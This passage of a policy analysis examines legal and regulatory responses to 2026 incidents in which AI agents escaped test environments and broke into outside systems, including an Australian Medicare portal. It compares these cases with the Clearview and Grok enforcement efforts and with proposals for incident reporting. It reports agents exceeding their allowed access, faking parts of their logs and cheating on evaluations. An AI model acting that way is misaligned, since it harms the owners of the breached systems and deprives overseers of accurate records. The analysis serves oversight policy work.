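Australia's computer-crime law covers acts abroad that have results in Australia. Section 478.1 of the federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data. A prosecutor would not have to show that OpenAI acted in Australia, but the Attorney-General must consent before anyone prosecutes a foreign company for conduct that took place entirely overseas.

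Fault, the state of mind that makes an act a crime, is harder to prove. A prosecutor must show that the accused intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), said AI agents are "a poor fit" for this offence. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot have intent or knowledge in law, so the prosecutor has to prove what the company or its staff intended and knew.

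An unusual rule in the Criminal Code could help, because it lets a prosecutor establish a company's intention by proving that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. But the Code attributes physical acts to a company through its employees, agents and officers, and a software agent is not an "agent" under that rule. The prosecutor could reply that the employees who launched the test caused the access. Even then, evidence that those employees were careless would not prove that OpenAI wanted its model to enter the portal or knew that it would.

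Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argued for prosecution, saying OpenAI could easily have prevented the break-in by disconnecting the computer from the internet. He may be right that the company was careless, but this offence requires more than carelessness.

In late September, The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that the government would pursue criminal charges if possible but had not yet determined who was legally responsible. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites the Guardian for the news on 10 November that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties. When reporters asked Albanese that day whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. The government has since started considering a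 new offence for companies that fail to prevent harm by their models.

A conviction would have cost OpenAI little. The offence carries up to two years in prison, which the usual formula converts to a maximum fine of A$198,000 for a company. OpenAI was spending more than A$700,000 a day on reviewing its agents' past conduct, so the maximum fine was less than it spent on seven hours of that review.

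### The parliamentary hearings

An Australian parliamentary committee can summon witnesses, and the Houses can punish anyone who refuses to appear. A person faces up to six months in prison or a fine of up to A$5,000, and a company faces a fine of up to A$25,000. These powers are of little use against someone who stays in California. A Senate committee wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asking them to appear on 1 October, and neither company sent anyone. Both cited the short notice, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026).

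Five days later OpenAI did appear at a hearing in Sydney before a separate committee, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Altman declined to attend and sent Kwon, who began with an apology. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, notes that Altman would have attracted more coverage.

The committee got useful information anyway. Kwon agreed that nobody might have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent its email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Albanese had mentioned four in September, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had said that the agent's activity on three of them appeared "entirely normal" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent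 hacks Medicare web portal*, 2026). OpenAI also said it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would welcome a compulsory reporting law.

Parliamentary privilege protects witnesses from having their evidence used against them in court. Kwon could therefore speak more freely than in a police interview, but prosecutors would have had to prove the same facts with other evidence. Similar protection at the anti-corruption commission had made it harder to convict people over Robodebt.

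Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the hearing that the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems and would have reported any within days. Australian officials could not check that claim against Anthropic's records without the company's permission.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a company in New York, shows what can happen when a foreign company does not want a country's business or goodwill. It copied billions of photographs from websites and social media and built a searchable database of the faces in them. A police officer can upload a picture of an unknown person and get matching photographs with links to their online sources. The database includes people around the world who have never heard of the company.

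Several European regulators have found that Clearview AI broke data protection law. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was complying with the original order. In September 2024 the Dutch Data Protection Authority announced a fine of €30.5 million and threatened up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the Netherlands or the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. It did not lodge an objection, so under Dutch law it could not appeal.

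Clearview was probably right that the Dutch authority could not enforce its fine. An authority can usually collect an unpaid fine by seizing money or property, but the Dutch authority found no obvious Clearview assets within its reach. American courts often enforce foreign judgments between private parties, but they generally do not enforce foreign fines. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1825 that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another", and many states' laws on foreign judgments exclude fines. British courts generally do not enforce foreign penalties either. In October 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, saying that the company had ignored the European fines.

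#### The British rulings

Britain's information commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. Clearview appealed, arguing that British data protection law did not cover it.

The law applies to a company outside the UK if it processes data in connection with monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal accepted that Clearview's work was connected with its customers' monitoring of people in the UK. But by then its customers were all foreign police and security bodies or their contractors, and the tribunal held that the activities of foreign states fell outside the law's scope. It therefore overturned the fine and the deletion order.

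The information commissioner appealed, and in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling. It held that serving foreign governments does not exempt a private company from the law. It also interpreted "monitoring" to include automatically collecting and sorting people's data for someone to use later. The case went back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal. After more than three years of litigation, the commissioner had established his power to fine the company but had not collected any money.

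The Upper Tribunal's reasoning could matter in other AI cases, since many developers collect data about British people from abroad. But even if the commissioner eventually wins, he will need Clearview to pay the fine voluntarily or to have assets he can seize.

#### What did change Clearview's conduct

Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, also investigated Clearview, and in 2021 ordered it to stop collecting images of people in Australia and to delete the ones it had. In 2023 a tribunal agreed that the Privacy Act covered the company, and Clearview then dropped its appeal. In August 2024 the privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, decided against further action, partly because the company already faced investigations and a lawsuit elsewhere.

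The American lawsuits had more effect, and the plaintiffs there could sue where Clearview had its business. In 2022, Clearview settled a case that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under Illinois's strict law on collecting face scans. It agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private businesses nationwide. In a separate class action, Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so in March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave the victims a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time.

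European regulators can still punish Clearview's customers. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using the software, and the Dutch authority warned that any Dutch organisation using it could face a heavy fine. This takes away the company's European market, but it doesn't protect a Dutch woman whose face is in the database when an American police force searches it.

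### The Grok image scandal

Unlike Clearview, which had no European customers to lose, the social network X had millions. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

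#### Why Ofcom could investigate X but not the Grok app

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act applies to foreign services that have many UK users or target the UK. X is a "user-to-user service" because people can see what others post there, so it must assess the risk of illegal content and remove such content quickly once it knows about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw or internet providers block the site.

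Grok also has its own website and app. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague there and saves it to his phone has not shared it with another user of the service. The Act was written mainly for websites where people share things, so it treated the same image differently depending on where it was made. Ofcom said on 3 February that, because of the way the Act treats chatbots, it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone service. It was still considering whether xAI had broken a separate rule that requires services publishing pornography to check users' ages.

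Data protection law, the basis of the Irish inquiry into X, does not have this gap, because it covers an image of a real person whichever service made it. The information commissioner opened investigations into both X and xAI on the day of Ofcom's statement. The government also brought into force an offence of creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent, and said it would extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots.

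#### The Commission's investigation and the blocks

On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and the Commission had used it to fine X €120 million the month before, over matters unrelated to Grok. The law was again harder to apply to the standalone app, since its strictest duties apply to very large platforms such as X. In July the Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies to image-making tools as well as to the platforms where people post the pictures.

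A Dutch court moved faster than the Commission. Offlimits, a group that fights online abuse, brought a case against xAI, and in March 2026 an Amsterdam judge ordered the company to stop Grok from making such images of people in the Netherlands or face a penalty of €100,000 a day.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. All three restored access by early February, after the company promised new safeguards. X had limited image-making on its platform to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and would block the creation of such images where they were illegal. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still sometimes made sexualised pictures of people even when told that the subjects had not consented.

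### Comparing the levers

Blocking was the quickest measure, and it may have helped change Grok. But X announced its restrictions two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, while the Commission and California's attorney general were also pressing the company, so nobody can say which government persuaded it. Blocks also hurt a country's own users, and people can get around them with a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from another country.

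Brazil forced X to pay its fines by blocking the platform and seizing money held in the country. In August 2024, Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes blocked X because it had ignored orders to suspend accounts and no longer had a legal representative in Brazil. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet business of X's owner, Elon Musk, and had about $3.3 million taken from the two companies to cover X's fines. X then appointed a representative and paid the rest of what it owed, and the block ended in October. Seizing Starlink's money worked because Starlink had customers and bank accounts in Brazil, but it was legally questionable, since Starlink is a different company with different shareholders.

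Local offices can also provide evidence. On 3 February 2026 French prosecutors searched X's Paris office in an investigation that covered Grok's images, and summoned Musk for questioning. The prosecutors could not have searched X's headquarters in the United States. But a branch office may hold few of the relevant records, and employees there may know little about how engineers abroad tested a model.

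Courts are sometimes reluctant to apply a local order worldwide. In April 2024 Australia's online safety commissioner got a temporary order for X to hide videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church from users everywhere. The next month Justice Geoffrey Kennett declined to extend it, partly because courts in other countries would probably ignore an Australian order that controlled what their residents could see. A similar worry would apply if an Australian judge ordered OpenAI to change tests it ran in California, although the harm in the Medicare case happened in Australia.

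Blocking ChatGPT in Australia would have been a poor response to the Medicare breach, because the agent visited the public portal from abroad and could have done so even if no Australian had access to OpenAI's products. The government could have stopped buying from the company. In February 2025 it banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices on security grounds, and it needed no proof of a crime. A similar ban on OpenAI would have reduced the company's sales and hurt its reputation, but it would also have taken away a tool that many public servants use.

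Publicity had the most visible effect on OpenAI. Five days after Albanese announced the breach, the company apologised and promised an Australian task force, and a week later Kwon was in Sydney. The pressure worked because OpenAI wants to sell to Australians and build there. Clearview has had years of bad publicity, but its main customers are American police forces, which care more about whether the software finds suspects than about the company's reputation. Publicity also depends on somebody discovering the incident, and in the Medicare case OpenAI did.

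PM&C's review recommends that the Australian government encourage AI companies to put research, training and safety work in Australia, to "maximise leverage" over them. In December 2025 OpenAI signed a preliminary agreement with NextDC, an Australian company, on a data centre in Sydney worth about A$7 billion. It would be harder for a company with buildings, staff and contracts in Australia to ignore an Australian court than it was for Clearview to ignore the Dutch regulator. But the government may also be slower to threaten an investment that it sought and that employs its voters.

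## Would new powers close the gaps?

New powers could close some of the gaps that the 2026 break-ins exposed. No law clearly required OpenAI to report that its agents had entered other people's computers, and few officials had any way to halt its tests. Legislators in several countries want to change that, but none of the main proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. A duty to report also works only if the company notices the incident, and a company that expects punishment may stop looking for incidents.

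### Australia's planned regulator

On 10 November 2026, seven weeks after the public learned of the Medicare breach, the Australian government said it would create an AI safety regulator. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to the Associated Press's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

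Bot Mutiny lists six duties that the government is considering. Companies would have to keep their models secure throughout development and use, manage serious risks, notify the government rapidly of incidents, let outsiders evaluate their models, publish safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. The regulator could penalise companies that failed to comply. The AI Safety Institute would evaluate the models and would have a legal basis for doing so, which it now lacks.

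The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review led by the prime minister's department (PM&C), but this commits it to less than it seems. PM&C advised the government only to "consider" a compulsory, time-limited duty to report. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations contain no reporting rule or start date. PM&C also suggested exchanging staff with AI companies, because developers know the most about their own models. This would help officials understand the technology, but some might later have to investigate a former colleague.

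A 72-hour reporting deadline would have alerted the government to the Medicare breach 26 days earlier. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so if the new law gave companies 72 hours from learning of a break-in, as New York's law will for the incidents it covers, the government would have heard by 15 August. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before that. It would also give the most time to the companies that monitor their agents least, because they take the longest to find out. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, wants reporting to happen "immediately", but a company cannot report a breach until it notices it.

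Finding qualified staff may be harder than passing the law. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked of the people who would test models and investigate incidents, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society has an interest in more jobs for its members, but the question is fair because AI companies pay far more than governments do for the same skills.

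### A "failure to prevent" offence

The existing Australian computer-crime offence was a poor fit for the Medicare breach because a prosecutor would have had to prove that OpenAI intended the access. PM&C suggested exploring an offence that avoids this problem. A company would commit it if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take "reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

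The idea comes from corruption law. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it can show it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors do not have to prove the directors knew about the bribe. Australia adopted a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024, with a maximum fine of at least A$33 million, or 10% of annual turnover if that is more. The maximum fine for the offence that might have applied to OpenAI was A$198,000.

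The comparison with bribery is imperfect because a bribe is already a crime committed by a person, which the company is liable for not stopping, whereas a model cannot commit a crime. Parliament would therefore have to define "harmful conduct" itself. A broad definition could make a developer criminally liable for a chatbot's bad advice, while a short list of acts might omit new kinds of harm that agents cause. Parliament would also have to decide who is liable when a customer gives a safe model reckless instructions, since PM&C's wording puts the offence on the developer.

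Much would then depend on which steps a court thought reasonable. A court could easily find that Anthropic should have checked whether its hacking test was connected to the internet. The case against OpenAI would be harder to make, because its models escaped through a software flaw nobody had known about. Prosecutors would probably rely on earlier warning signs, such as the irregular activity OpenAI noticed in May.

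Toby Walsh, the AI researcher who called for OpenAI's prosecution, told the Guardian that it is "almost impossible to fine" AI companies enough and that the people running them should be criminally liable. Trying these executives would usually require extradition, because most of them live in the United States. American courts generally allow extradition only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, and Congress has passed no equivalent offence. The new offence would also come too late to cover the June breach.

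### Changes to SB 53

OpenAI asked California on 21 August to toughen SB 53, a law it had declined to support until the governor signed it. The company wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, and strengthen cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI defines a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

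The monitoring duty is the most useful part of this, because it covers the weeks when nobody knows an incident has happened. The word "could" also matters, because it would cover near misses. The definition fits the Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic break-ins, and probably the Medicare breach. It would probably leave out the German wiki and the model that posted to GitHub, because neither clearly involved getting past an outsider's security. Both events were signs that OpenAI had lost control of its agents before or around the time of the Hugging Face attack.

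Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, argued that the changes could also protect OpenAI from competition, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Monitoring every training run takes staff and computing power, which would burden a small developer more than OpenAI. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier. The objection is weaker if the new duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as some of SB 53's duties already do. But small developers can train dangerous models too, so exempting them would leave a gap.

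Kimura accepted that the changes might both serve OpenAI's interests and be necessary. Nathan Calvin, who followed the company's dealings over the original bill, mocked its claim to have supported SB 53. But he welcomed the request, because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release. California's legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI published its request, and no amendment appears to have passed.

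#### Lower thresholds

Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, want to go further and argue that model theft or a loss of control should be reportable even if nobody is hurt. More generally, they think the test should be whether an event would change the government's understanding of the risks, as an unexpected behaviour or a security failure might. Both the wiki and the GitHub post would be reportable under that test.

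A threshold that low could bring the agency more reports than it can handle. OpenAI alone counted more than 80 losses of control during testing, and METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Arnold and Llerena would fit the paperwork to the incident, letting developers cover most incidents in periodic reports and, in an emergency, send a bare notice first and the details after the danger has passed. An agency with power to write regulations could also stop requiring reports on a category of incident once officials understood it well, without waiting for legislators.

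They also want agencies to have the investigative powers that California's emergency office lacks, because a short summary cannot show how hard the sandbox was to escape or whether the developer ignored earlier warnings.

#### Sharing reports

A report is of little use if it stays with an office that cannot act on it. Arnold and Llerena want states to share reports with governors, legislators and federal officials, and to warn companies that have the same software flaw. They add that Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries that sign an agreement to protect it. If the United States signed one, an American agency could learn from reports that companies have to file in the EU but not in the United States.

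Wider sharing makes leaks more likely, and a company may write a more guarded report if it expects prosecutors to read it. Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules for this reason.

### An AI accident investigator

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, modelled on the NTSB, the American transport investigator. The Australian charity Good Ancestors asked for something less formal in *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission urging its government to set up a specialised response to AI incidents. The submission describes an agent that is told to gather market research and breaks into confidential databases to get it. Less than ten months later, OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal while researching medical spending.

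Good Ancestors had also surveyed 64 experts, and more than 93% rated Australia's measures against loss of control inadequate. Because the charity campaigns on AI risk, its survey is not neutral evidence, but events soon supported the experts' view.

Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board, created by the Cyber Security Act 2024 (Protiviti, 2025), could do some of this work. It reviews serious cyberattacks without assigning blame and can require the companies involved to hand over documents. A company that refuses faces a maximum penalty of only about A$100,000, and the board would have trouble collecting even that from a company with no assets in Australia.

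Besides documents, an AI investigator would need the activity logs, the instructions the agent received, the design of the test environment and access to the model itself, so that it could repeat the test. It would also need the power to order a company to preserve evidence, especially since investigators found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their logs. An investigator with statutory powers could also have examined OpenAI's safeguards, which METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to examine.

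A full investigation may come too late to be useful. The NTSB took 20 months to report on the Uber crash in Arizona, and an AI company may replace its best model several times in that period. The NTSB partly avoids this problem by issuing urgent recommendations before it finishes, and an AI investigation board could do the same. The board's findings about test environments and monitoring would probably still be useful after the model involved had been replaced.

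### Licences and an industry body

A licence shifts the burden of going to court from the regulator to the company. California could suspend Cruise's driverless cars in 22 days because the company needed a permit, whereas the state's attorney general must persuade a judge before he can restrict OpenAI's tests. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the rules on AI, including the lack of a power to stop, evidence of safety before release, access to models, and controls on training and internal use.

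Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American testing body on 14 July, a week before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to Faegre Drinker, the body would be independent and industry-funded, and would test models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but passing the tests might later become a condition of release in the United States. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar plan for a body reporting to the SEC, though the White House was considering several options.

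Both plans draw on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Federal law requires most brokers to join, and FINRA can fine them or bar them from the business under the SEC's supervision. A voluntary version for AI would lack all of that. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that even FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

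Requiring a licence to release a model would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test. It might even require developers to run more hacking tests before release, which are dangerous if the sandbox leaks. The licence would have to cover the test environment as well as the product, much as a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses needs approval for its building. Officials would then have to inspect work that AI companies guard closely, and they do not yet have agreed standards for a secure sandbox. Without them, a licensing office would either approve whatever the companies proposed or delay everything.

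On 4 September, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, the state legislators who wrote their states' AI safety laws, asked AI companies to agree to a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework without waiting for a law. The developers would negotiate it together and outsiders would verify that they kept to it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Unlike a licence, a pact could cover internal tests immediately.

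The legislators said their pact was no replacement for government action. A company that broke it would face no legal penalty unless the pact was also a contract. Rivals that agree to slow down their products also risk breaking American competition law, which generally forbids competitors to restrict output together. The companies would probably want an exemption or official approval first, which would bring back the delay the legislators hoped to avoid.

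### Would punishment discourage disclosure?

The hardest objection to nearly all of these proposals is that punishing developers that report AI incidents may discourage others from reporting them. Officials often learn of an incident only because the developer tells them.

OpenAI's experience gives the objection some support. Nine days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins, having checked more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Nobody had sued OpenAI at that point. Over the next four months, a senator opened an inquiry, a nonprofit and California's attorney general sued, and the European Commission demanded documents. Since the California complaint relies on OpenAI's own count of its losses of control, another company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to keep one.

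But OpenAI did not disclose reliably when it faced no penalty either. It announced its role in the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had made the attack public. It waited at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, although no Australian law clearly penalised the breach. It also kept disclosing after the investigations began. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. By then the company was under so much scrutiny that hiding anything would have been risky. One company's behaviour over five months cannot settle the question.

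#### What concealment is worth

Suppose a developer finds that its agent has broken into a business without being noticed, and there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone else will find out. If the fine for the break-in is $10 million, reporting it costs the developer $10 million and hiding it costs $1 million on average. The law would have to add a penalty of more than $90 million for concealment to make hiding the break-in more expensive on average than reporting it.

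If the law cut the fine by 80% for a company that reports promptly, reporting would cost $2 million, and a concealment penalty of just over $10 million would be enough to make hiding more expensive. If audits and whistleblowers also raised the chance of discovery to one in two, hiding would cost $5 million on average even without that penalty. SB 53's maximum penalty for any violation, including failure to report, is $1 million, which is too low to make reporting the less expensive choice in the first two cases.

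Lawsuits, reputation and conscience also influence real companies. Still, the arithmetic suggests that leniency for prompt reports and a better chance of discovery would do more to encourage reporting than very large fines alone. Illinois's audits and protection for whistleblowers, which the Commons committee also lists as a gap in Britain, therefore help a reporting duty work.

#### What aviation did

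Aviation has dealt with the same problem for half a century. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the reports. NASA removes names before sharing them, and the FAA may not use them to bring a case. If the FAA learns of an accidental violation some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days will usually still avoid a penalty. NASA has received more than two million reports.

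Denmark saw a larger change. A 2001 law protected air traffic controllers who reported their errors promptly, except in cases such as gross negligence, and made it an offence not to report. Controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and filed more than 900 in the first year under the new law. The law's combination of protection and punishment matters.

These schemes mainly protect individuals, whereas AI developers are companies with far more to gain from hiding a failure. A less reassuring precedent is the FAA's scheme for airlines, which lets an airline avoid a fine if it discloses a violation and fixes it at once. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, but an FAA supervisor let it keep flying some of them for days, so the company kept the benefit of breaking the rule. Two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement, and the airline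 later paid $7.5 million.

#### Separate channels

One reply to the objection is to separate learning from punishment, as aviation does. A developer would report near misses, such as an escape that harmed nobody, to a body that cannot fine it, and would report actual break-ins to a regulator that can. NASA's scheme similarly excludes accidents and crimes from its protection. In Australia, the AI Safety Institute could receive reports of near misses, and the new regulator could receive reports of break-ins. Independent Australia's *AI near misses* proposes a register of near misses that would show what went wrong, who noticed, who acted and whether the fix worked.

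PM&C's fourth recommendation moves partly in this direction by suggesting protection for developers that report incidents or near misses, similar to the existing limits on how officials may use what a cyberattack victim tells them. But a victim has usually done nothing worse than run a weak system, while the developer's agent caused the harm. Broad protection could let a careless company avoid punishment by reporting, and it would fit poorly with the new criminal offence.

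Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize or combine their reports. Concealing who reported is harder in AI than in aviation. Many thousands of pilots report to NASA each year, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a reader could often guess which one had lost control of an agent.

Anonymous reports are also not enough for the people whose systems an agent has entered. Services Australia needed to know which server to repair, and two of the three organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed. A developer should therefore have to tell the victim in every case, even if it reports to the government through a protected channel.

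The protection should also apply only to the report, not to the facts behind it. A prosecutor could not quote a developer's confession from the report in court, but could still subpoena the logs. Developers would want broader protection, because a prosecutor who learns of an incident from the victim will soon know which logs to request. Broader protection would probably produce fuller reports, but it would make the worst incidents harder to punish.
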